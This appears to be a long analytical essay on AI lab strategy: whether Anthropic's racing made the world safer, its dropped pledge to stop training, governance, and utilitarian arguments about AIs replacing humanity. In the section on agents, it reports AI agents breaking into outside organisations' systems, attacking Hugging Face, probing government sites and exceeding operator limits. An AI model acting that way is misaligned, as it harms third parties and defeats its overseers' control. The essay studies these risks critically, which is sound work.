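Ben Hoffman argued in 2017 that OpenAI made humanity less safe. He reasoned that if people can do anything in advance about the dangers of superintelligence, they need time to do it, and a new laboratory that speeds up AI research leaves them less. He also worried about OpenAI's openness, but that concern no longer applied once the company became more secretive. His concern about speed still applied, since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 drew a great deal of money and several new competitors into the field.

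In his 2022 essay, Alexander compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, although many people in the field believed that the best hope was to delay superintelligence.

He still advised against turning against the companies. He thought a campaign to shame them would mostly hurt the ones that could be shamed, and that safety researchers would lose funding, access to models and the goodwill of other AI researchers. He hoped friendly companies might agree on common rules, or slow down near the end. But when he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, some told him they thought somebody else was working on it.

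Companies wrote safety rules, and in 2026 some of their leaders called for slowing down, but by then the companies were much richer and had much more to lose by stopping.

### Statements about the frontier

In its 2023 statement of views, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, argued in late 2025 that its leaders had gone further in private, repeatedly giving early investors, employees and others the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities and would release only second-best models. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the first investors, had this impression.

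Anthropic's defenders reply that an impression is much weaker than a commitment, and that people in AI safety may have heard what they wanted to hear. This is a fair response to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it is a weaker defense of the strategy of building AI to prevent dangerous AI, because some people gave the company their money or work on the understanding that it would not add to the race.

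The release of Claude 3 in March 2024 was an early test. In the forum discussion *Anthropic announces new SOTA Claude 3* (SOTA means "state of the art"), one commenter argued that Anthropic had to be a serious competitor in the industry for others to adopt its safety practices, and that slightly better scores on a few selected measures, a year after GPT-4, would hardly accelerate the race. Another replied that the perception of a lead can matter more than the scores.

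Nobody could make the same defence in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tied with OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra on one index of general capability and led it by three points on another.

Amodei now defends leading the field as part of the strategy. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says he has learned from experience that a company influences its rivals far more from the frontier. That autumn Anthropic also drew criticism for a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better, and he wrote in his November essay that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading.

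The same essay concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This acceleration is the added risk, d, in the inequality for entering the race. Amodei thinks the benefits have outweighed that risk, but he gives no estimate of either.

### The pledge to stop

When Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to stop training an AI system, and not to deploy it, unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Version 3 dropped this promise in February 2026. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

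The company also blamed the political climate. Amodei had wanted laws that would bind everyone, but the Trump administration opposed strong regulation. Anthropic argued that without such laws, a careful company that paused would only let less careful ones determine how fast AI developed.

This was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and stopping hurts most when rivals carry on. Holden Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made its earlier, specific commitments, but he works there now and argued for the change. He says that making such specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious goals are better.

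In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep the promises. But he thinks it broke faith with people who had relied on them, and made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. That loss of trust is a serious problem for a company that says it will slow down if others do. In the stopping game with a 20% risk of takeover, a developer needs to be 80% confident that its rival will stop, and Anthropic's rivals now have less reason to be that confident in Anthropic.

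If Anthropic honestly came to believe that pausing unilaterally would make the world less safe, keeping its promise would have meant doing something it thought harmful. That may excuse the company for changing its mind, but it also shows how little a voluntary promise can guarantee. Outsiders have to consider what a company will do if its leaders stop agreeing with the promise.

### Who can hold the company to its word

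Part of Anthropic's answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a legal structure that can appoint a majority of the company's board. The company consults the Trust on changes to its scaling policy and, before releasing a model, sends it reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. The Trust is meant to keep the company to its mission when shareholders would prefer something else.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, questioned whether the Trust had real power over the company. The Trust's strength depends on how easily the board and shareholders can change or override its powers. The critique asked Anthropic to publish the full agreement, announce any changes to it and say whether the Trust had elected any directors.

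Samin says Anthropic's leaders have quietly backed away from commitments, misled people with a stake in the company and lobbied against strong regulation. He also thinks the company's governance is unlikely to hold under real pressure. He wants people to treat Anthropic as a normal frontier laboratory, and asks its employees to consider stopping work on general capabilities or pressing for stronger governance.

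One objection to Samin is that "untrustworthy" is too vague a charge unless he says which standard the company has failed and how it compares with other laboratories. Another is that leaders sometimes change their minds, so a broken expectation does not prove that they were lying. Both objections are reasonable, but for someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic, whether its leaders lied matters less than whether the company will keep its next commitment when doing so becomes difficult. The Trust did not stop the company from dropping its best-known commitment, though the Trust's members may have agreed with the decision.

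Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned the same month. In his farewell he wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. He said he had seen the same thing in himself and in wider society. His account suggests that good intentions were under strain inside the company, but he did not identify a decision that went wrong as a result.

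### Agents in other people's systems

The incidents of 2026 are relevant to whether a careful laboratory is safer than its rivals. In the most serious one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured.

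Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of this misconfiguration, not as evidence that its models had bad goals. It later retreated from the letter. The distinction matters less than it might seem, because a well-aligned model should not attack strangers' computers even in a badly configured test. Amodei took a stricter line in September, writing that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

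The laboratories are hard to rank from these cases because there are only a few, the companies ran different tests, and a company that looks harder for its own failures will find more. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) says that Anthropic's models are obviously better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways. That would benefit today's users, but it is much less certain that the advantage would carry over to superintelligence, and Anthropic's models still did something that its staff had not authorised.

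The companies did at least disclose what had happened. METR, which tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, also publish reports on the risks of their models. Mowshowitz says these often reveal things that are embarrassing for the laboratories and very alarming. Rivals and lawmakers can learn from such reports, and a company with no interest in safety would have little reason to write them. But Mowshowitz doubts that a rule requiring them would do much to restrain a company that wanted to game it.

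### What rivals copied, and what they left alone

Safety policies are the best example of a practice that spread. After Anthropic published its scaling policy, OpenAI and DeepMind wrote their own frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act later required such frameworks. Anthropic lists this among its policy's successes. CA23, who thinks the company's overall strategy is deeply flawed, agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success has helped it influence policy.

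The British government also asked leading companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of them might have written one without Anthropic's example. Adopting such a policy is also easier than achieving its purpose. Anthropic admits that its own policy did not produce agreement about how dangerous particular models are, and that governments have moved slowly. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop, it also gave its rivals a reason not to make one.

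Rivals have not copied several of the safety measures that Amodei cites. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, published nine criticisms of Anthropic, and Amodei answered with a list of things the company had done for safety at a cost to its business. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block some legitimate research, and competitors use this to sell their more permissive models. He believes Anthropic is still the only frontier company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, including those operating through other countries. These examples are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but not that other companies will follow.

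Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had a similar result. The company risked a $200 million deal by refusing to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. D'Ancona writes that OpenAI took over the business, so the military still got its AI, which broadly fits the replacement argument. But many ChatGPT users cancelled their subscriptions, and Claude rose to the top of the app rankings. Customers can reward a company for restraint, and this may encourage other companies, even if it happened too late to change OpenAI's decision.

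Calvin criticized Anthropic for, among other things, making deals for $500 billion worth of computing, having a team to design its own chips, and spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. That explains why the company did them, but ordinary business of this kind also speeds up the race. Amodei thinks the company's costly safety decisions far outweigh Calvin's list. Cost is a good test of sincerity, but it doesn't measure how much each decision raised or lowered the risk of a takeover.

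The record on legislation is mixed too. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, when regulating AI was unpopular. In autumn 2026, however, somebody leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with congressional offices. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, and critics thought it would make it far too hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

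Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said the company meant any override of state law to be narrow, and would revise the text to make the states' role clearer. He also said the company wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court to block a model if an independent evaluator's assessment supported this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, since a company's opening draft tends to become the most that it gets. By the end of November Amodei was saying that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Outside criticism seems to have changed the company's position, which suggests that its influence on the law is safest when outsiders scrutinize it.

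### Delays and pauses

Anthropic has held back models more than once. According to Amodei, the company had a powerful model in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it because he worried about the risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, which supports his claim that restraint by one company causes little delay. The episode is a weak test of whether other companies would follow such restraint, because Anthropic held back quietly and its rivals had no example to follow.

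Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, only selected partners could use them, to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result. The delay gave defenders time to prepare. But such a delay does not necessarily slow the race, because a company can still use a model to build the next one while keeping it from customers.

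Some laboratories have gone further and paused training. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, according to the Associated Press, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government sites. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits its operators set.

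OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a new model. If the company used the time to fix the fault, the delay served its purpose. Still, these pauses mostly followed accidents, and a company that stops only after an accident will be too late if the first serious one is a takeover.

The pauses also weaken the argument Anthropic gave in February, when its leaders said that stopping alone would help nobody. Within months, both companies had stopped some training for weeks, and neither had dropped out of the lead. Companies can evidently take short pauses without falling behind, but none has tested whether it could stop for a year and remain a leader.

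Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and alignment, and will wait 14 days after training a model before using it for capabilities research on the next one.

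These steps are small by Amodei's own standards. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and 14 days is less than a quarter of even the lower figure. He has also said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about 12% of a year. But no critic could have made the company delay even that long, and one would expect a more careful developer to delay without an accident forcing it to.

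### Pacing the frontier

The delay was part of a wider campaign for a slower pace. The campaign also included the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Amodei and other technology workers signed in July. In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave.

Critics had asked for a pause since 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models at the time could hardly act or deceive, and studying them to prepare for dangerous ones would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is plausible for alignment research, but governments could have used three more years to work on other problems, such as how to verify an agreement, which by Anthropic's own account may take decades.

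He now wants companies to use the time to fix weak monitoring and containment, improve alignment, learn to read what happens inside models, and develop tests that models cannot evade, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (2026). Companies would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing a model beyond a certain level of ability, instead of pausing indefinitely. Governments might have to relax competition law so companies could discuss such limits.

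Embedding evaluators was the one step Anthropic took without waiting for others. The evaluators were supposed to have access to its offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and to be free to publish their findings, subject to a few limits. OpenAI promised to match this within days, and the White House accord later that month recommended similar steps to the whole industry. This sequence is probably the clearest case so far of a race to the top.

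The promise has since narrowed. Both companies have let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz reports that neither gives them the full access an employee would have, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. This worry is understandable, but the evaluators were meant to make other promises verifiable. If a company can decide what the evaluators see, its rivals cannot be sure that the evaluators would notice a secret training run.

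According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models and suggested that these figures could help to set a common pace of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. Inspectors could use it to compare models before release, but it would not capture later training, which can also make a model more dangerous.

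None of this had obviously slowed frontier AI development by the end of the year. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 two months after Amodei's essay. In the same week, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up AI research, and several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said there was a material risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz agreed that the danger was real but thought many people had overreacted.

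Miotti, whose organisation wants a ban on superintelligence, says that slowing down does nothing about the threat of extinction. That seems too strong, because extra time helps if researchers or governments use it. But slowing down reduces the risk only if somebody solves alignment in that time, or is willing to stop if nobody has.

### Soares's criticism, and what Anthropic can answer

Nate Soares wrote about this gap in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic sold shares to the public. He describes leaders who say that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He asks whether this makes it moral to build something that threatens everyone's life, and whether being paid billions to do so makes a difference. He is not confident of the answer, but he is sure that anyone who takes on the task has an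 even greater duty to do everything they can to "change the circumstances".

This argument does not depend on the rule, because someone could accept that it is better for Anthropic to build than to stand aside and still think that its leaders owe the public a much greater effort to end the race. Soares thinks even their statements fall short. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in an interview whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei talked instead about what Coxon had meant by resigning, and later said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Hubinger, Amodei's employee, had put the chance of extinction above 10%.

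Amodei's October reply to Calvin is the fullest answer to this kind of charge, although he wrote it before Soares's essay. He could point to his support for state laws, his call in June for a government power to block models, and his defence of export controls against the wishes of business partners Anthropic depends on. His essay of 30 November added the delayed training run and a proposal for a federal law that would, among other things, let regulators block the training of models above a certain capability level if their safeguards were inadequate. Such a law would change the circumstances a good deal if Congress passed it.

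But Amodei does not quite accept Soares's description of him as a leader who would like everyone to stop developing AI and cannot make them. Amodei writes that stopping is undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes it nor how he would find out in time that he was wrong.

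Mowshowitz also passes on Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would favor or oppose an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. Nobody meets the standard of doing "everything in your power", so a specific request like this is more useful. A plain answer might anger the Trump administration, but it would hurt Anthropic much less than delaying Mythos did, and other developers would learn whether the company really wants a way out of the race.

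CA23 thinks Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, spend its lead on alignment research, and then gamble on a pivotal act. In November Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should eventually surrender some decisions to superintelligence. It also described an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of Axios's next article, reports Amodei's denial. He opposes handing government to AI, and says the earlier report confused this with letting AI do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

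An old slide and anonymous remarks are weak evidence of what a company will do, and Amodei has clearly denied that a handover is the plan. But his denial leaves open what the plan is, and good intentions are not a substitute for one. Mowshowitz argues that once somebody has built a superintelligence, there will be very strong pressure to let it take over, and that the known alternatives all look worse in some way.

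### The comparison nobody can make

It is hard to tell whether these companies have made the world safer, because nobody can observe or easily describe what would have happened without them. Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, but they might also have sped it up, since some of them had led its most important work. Perhaps no laboratory would have written a scaling policy in 2023, or perhaps governments would have demanded one sooner because no company seemed to be managing the problem.

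The size of Anthropic's lead gives a rough idea of the company's direct effect on the speed of AI progress. If its best model were three months ahead of anyone else's and the company vanished, the frontier would fall back by three months, assuming rivals carried on exactly as before. But rivals would react. They might slow down with one less competitor, or speed up with Anthropic's researchers and chips. Nobody can measure these indirect effects, which could easily be larger than three months in either direction.

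A small lead also leaves the company little time for caution, and CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than one month when it matters most.

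## Utilitarianism and the decision to build

Nobody can observe how dangerous the world would be without Anthropic, so its staff have to decide whether to keep building without knowing if they are lowering the risk. They also have to make value judgments about how bad a takeover would be and what odds of one are acceptable. Some critics say that too many people at the laboratories rely on utilitarianism for these judgments, which could lead them to accept a risk to humanity that almost everyone else would refuse.

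### Total utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing across all sentient beings. Its simplest version equates wellbeing with pleasure minus suffering. Three features of the theory could each support the building strategy.

Utilitarianism adds up wellbeing, so a small benefit to each of a billion people can outweigh a terrible loss to one person, and creating a new happy being improves the world just as helping an existing one does. A total utilitarian could therefore accept some danger to everyone now alive in return for cures, wealth and a very large future population.

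Under utilitarianism, the same amount of pleasure counts equally in a person, a shrimp or a computer, if computers can feel. Replacing humanity with happy AIs might then be no loss, and someone who believes this has less reason to avoid building an AI that could take over.

Total utilitarianism ranks gambles by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A total utilitarian would therefore want a laboratory to join the race to build advanced AI if that lowered the total risk of AI takeover from 20% to 18%, even if part of the 18% came from the laboratory's own systems.

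People who are not utilitarians may also prefer 18% over 20%. Utilitarianism can also count against building the AI, because the same sum that makes a great future so valuable makes losing it so bad.

### Hendrycks's argument

In *Suicidal Compassion*, his September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks describes the danger he sees. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. He is not a neutral observer, because he has advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and says that its competitor Anthropic has the strongest concentration of utilitarians.

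He first claims that if AIs become sentient, a utilitarian must count their wellbeing equally with ours. He grants that nobody has conclusive proof of AI sentience, but someone who maximizes expected value does not need it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that digital minds can feel, and that if they can, a given amount of electricity produces a thousand times as much wellbeing in them as in people. Giving them the electricity then has ten times the expected value of giving it to people.

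AIs might be much better than humans at turning resources into wellbeing. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains so much from whatever others give up that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers could one day build such beings, which they call "super-beneficiaries", and describe nine ways of doing so.

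Copying software is quick and cheap, so digital minds could soon outnumber people. They could also think thousands of times faster than we do, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

A more speculative way is to make pleasures stronger. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we evolved to feel stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineer could design a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human suffering.

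*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that this argument seems to confuse one being that gains enormously with many beings that each gain a little. A total utilitarian can ignore the difference, since the sums are the same. But some people think that no number of small claims can outweigh one person's life, and only a single AI with an enormous claim would trouble them.

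Hendrycks concludes that human survival becomes secondary for a utilitarian, who would do best by giving every resource to the AIs. He does not say that anyone at a laboratory wants people to die out, and he allows that perhaps none of the staff he names would endorse it. He worries about a choice between human survival and a much larger amount of wellbeing. For example, if the public voted to limit the power of AI and keep people in charge, utilitarians who thought this would deprive future AIs of too much wellbeing might be tempted to release an AI able to take over.

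Finally, he argues that people with such views hold influential posts, so he wants the American public to see utilitarianism in the AI industry as a "severe insider threat".

### The evidence for it

Hendrycks quotes Shulman and Bostrom accurately but makes them sound more in favor of replacing humanity than they are. They write that from "a simple utilitarian perspective" we ought to give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. But they are describing what that theory implies, and they go on to discuss other theories that reject this conclusion. They also warn that a naive way of respecting digital minds could be disastrous for people.

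Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium, and thinks the split shows which group utilitarians would choose if they had to pick one. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the compromise would be nearly ideal for both sides. A total utilitarian would get 99.99% of the best possible result. People might get more than 90% of what they wanted, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even 0.01% of its wealth would be far more than humanity has today.

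These numbers give a utilitarian a strong reason to take the compromise. Moving from 99.99% to 100% is worth a risk of losing everything only if that risk is below 0.01%, so a utilitarian who could choose the compromise would be foolish to risk human survival for the remaining 0.01%. The paper acknowledges the difficulty of making the arrangement last once people are far weaker than the minds they share the world with.

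Hendrycks's figures for the industry are weaker evidence because they are one researcher's estimates, not survey results. In AI Frontiers, he cites Andrew Critch's estimates that roughly 10% of people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and about 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimated that more than 1%, and perhaps as many as 10%, of AI developers feel all right about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who may not be typical.

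Critch's 2024 estimate also covers many motives besides utilitarianism. He lists people who put their own goals or their group's above everyone else's, people who think humanity deserves punishment for what it has done to the environment, and people who see AIs as humanity's children. Someone can believe that AI will be morally superior without believing that morality is about total wellbeing. So even if 10% is right, we can't infer from it how many utilitarians there are.

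He also points out that alignment may not be enough, because an AI could do exactly what its makers intended and still help to end humanity if they did not mind that result.

Hendrycks cites personal ties as evidence about particular people. He mentions that Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two central organisations of effective altruism and now works at Anthropic, and he lists marriages that connect senior staff to the movement. Effective altruism tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of its members lean towards utilitarianism. But a marriage or a past house-share is poor evidence of what somebody would do if human survival and total wellbeing conflicted.

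The two writers Hendrycks cites on handing control to AI have worked at Forethought, a think tank, rather than at a frontier laboratory. Matthew Adelstein argues for giving control to "philosophically reflective AIs", but Tom Davidson argues that a takeover by one human might be worse than a takeover by AI. Hendrycks notes that this is different from comparing AI with democracy.

The plainest statements in favor of replacing humanity come from people who don't argue from wellbeing. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of the methods that train many AI systems, has said that human extinction might be acceptable if people were holding the universe back. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly told Musk that digital life is the desirable next step. Hendrycks calls such people accelerationists because they value intelligence and growth for their own sake. He thinks utilitarians are more dangerous because there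 are more of them and their view sounds kind. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that the people who want AI to replace us are few but hold very influential positions.

Laboratory staff have mostly spoken publicly about how likely a catastrophe is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. These figures do not measure how bad the people who give them think extinction would be. The July letter in favour of a slowdown is slightly better evidence of their values, since many laboratory employees signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). People indifferent to human extinction would have had little reason to sign, though a utilitarian who wanted to be sure that AIs turned out happy might also ask for more time.

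### Why a total utilitarian might wait

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that total utilitarians should care far more about safety than about the speed of technological progress. If civilization spread through space, it could support so many happy lives that even a second of delay would lose an enormous number of them. But that number is a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would prevent. He thought reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

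That number is so large because civilization could last a very long time. Suppose it could last a billion years and would produce the same amount of wellbeing in each. A ten-million-year delay would then reduce the expected total by 1%, as would a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction. A one-year delay would reduce it by a billionth, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.0000001 percentage points.

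Waiting is also dangerous, and the danger matters much more than the lost time. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic destroys civilization, and superintelligence would prevent it, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce that risk, the delay would easily be worthwhile.

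Total utilitarianism therefore favours whichever option leaves the lowest risk of losing the future, whether that is building frontier AI or a long halt. Two total utilitarians, one working at Anthropic and one campaigning outside its offices, could agree completely about morality and disagree only about what would happen if Anthropic stopped building it.

However, they might also disagree about whether an AI takeover would lose the future. Let V be the value of a future in which people stay in control, A the value of one in which AIs replace us and flourish, and q the chance that AIs that take over do flourish. If a takeover that goes badly is worth nothing, its expected cost is

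V − qA

If A equals V, a takeover loses everything when q is zero and half when q is 50%. If A is ten times V and q is above 10%, a total utilitarian would prefer the takeover, which is the calculation Hendrycks fears.

But V may not be much smaller than A. People who kept control could create happy digital minds, once they knew how, and share the world with them. Under the 99.99% compromise, V would be 99.99% of A, and a takeover would be better only if q were higher than 99.99%. A utilitarian therefore has a reason to welcome a takeover only if they conclude that people would probably never allow so many digital minds, and that an AI nobody had managed to control would allow them.

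The second of these is hard to believe. In the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one commenter replied to Hendrycks that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue whatever strange goals it happened to have, so even someone who wants a universe of flourishing AIs has to solve alignment. Another commenter answered that an AI that aimed to maximize its own wellbeing might do that very well while killing everyone. This is possible, but an AI would be very unlikely to acquire that goal by accident.

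On their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even people who care about all kinds of minds should wait. They say most possible minds would not value the existence of minds unlike themselves, so the first superintelligence would probably take the resources that every other kind of civilization needs. They think backing off now is best both for people alive today and for future minds of any kind. Like the people they criticize, they reason largely from consequences, and they call for a global ban.

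### People alive now

Someone with a person-affecting view, who cares only about people who already exist, can be in much more of a hurry to build superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) explores what this view implies and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone with a fatal heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them.

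In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average if nobody builds superintelligence. If somebody builds it and it goes well, they all have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If a successful superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be about 33%.

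Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. This model allows only a choice between building now and never building, and it values the thousandth extra year as much as the first. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, so he also uses models in which each extra year matters less than the one before. In others, developers can wait while safety research continues. The best delay is then usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

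He also considers cases where safety research speeds up once people have a superintelligence to study. In many of these cases, the best plan is to build one quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. This resembles the building strategy, but it requires a developer who can pause just when a rival may be about to catch up.

Waiting is much harder to justify if only people alive today count than it is under total utilitarianism. With 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year. If the risk is 20% now, waiting a year improves the average person's chance of living to see a good outcome only if it lowers the risk to about 18%. In the billion-year calculation, a reduction of a ten-millionth of a percentage point was enough. A laboratory that expected a year of research to lower the risk from 20% to 19% should wait if it cares about the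 whole future, but build now if it cares only about how long people alive today will live.

This makes it doubtful that replacing utilitarians with people of more ordinary views would make the laboratories more cautious. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a similar result. In its model, it can be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but selfish people should accept even more, since they have only their own lives to lose. An executive in his sixties who wants to live to 200 might therefore be more dangerous than a utilitarian concerned that extinction would waste a billion years.

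Bostrom says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the analysis from the standpoint of existential risk because of length, and that deciding the best timing overall would require it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström is unconvinced by such caveats. He reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, writes that the race affects his own chances of reaching 65.

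The paper's case for speed has two weaknesses even if only living people matter. First, it adds up years of life, but people want more than that. A grandmother might refuse a good chance of living another thousand years if it meant a one-in-five chance that her grandchildren would die. Second, the result depends on how soon medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people were confident of a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years, but he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is.

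Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI startup and considers himself an effective altruist, cares about people alive today and is impartial towards AIs. He thinks human extinction would be a terrible tragedy, but not the loss of all future value, because an AI civilization might survive and have great value. He also thinks we know too little about the far future to be confident that delaying AI would improve it. But he thinks faster medical progress would clearly help people alive today, so he favours speeding up AI, with adequate safety measures.

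Barnett openly defends the position closest to the one Hendrycks describes. But much of his argument rests on his forecasts. He doubts that any single AI will become strong enough to take over the world, and expects even unaligned AIs to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people. He has said that he probably would not accept a 40-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction in exchange for curing ageing, so someone with his values who shared Soares's forecast would want to stop.

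Barnett's uncertainty about the far future does not clearly favour speed. If nobody can tell whether a delay helps in the long run, the same is true of acceleration, and a delay at least leaves people able to change their minds. Barnett can answer that being able to change course later does not help the people who die during the delay.

### The older critique of effective altruism and longtermism

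Other critics made related charges long before Hendrycks. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group several movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is one of the most important things we can do. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share a dream, rooted in eugenics, of a superior successor to humanity, and that this dream drives the attempt to build AGI.

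*They might turn me into a Luddite at this rate* (2023) quotes a passage that distinguishes three kinds of extinction to explain what alarms these critics. Terminal extinction means that our species stops existing. Final extinction means that it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction means that it has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. According to the passage, the TESCREAL movements care only about final and normative extinction, so they could accept the end of our species if the right sort of beings replaced it.

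This fits the "simple utilitarian perspective" that Shulman and Bostrom describe. Hendrycks adds that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes used separate terms for threats to humans and threats to all intelligent life that began on Earth. A laboratory that used "existential risk" only for the second kind of threat could truthfully say that it was minimizing existential risk while giving little weight to a future in which AIs had replaced everyone.

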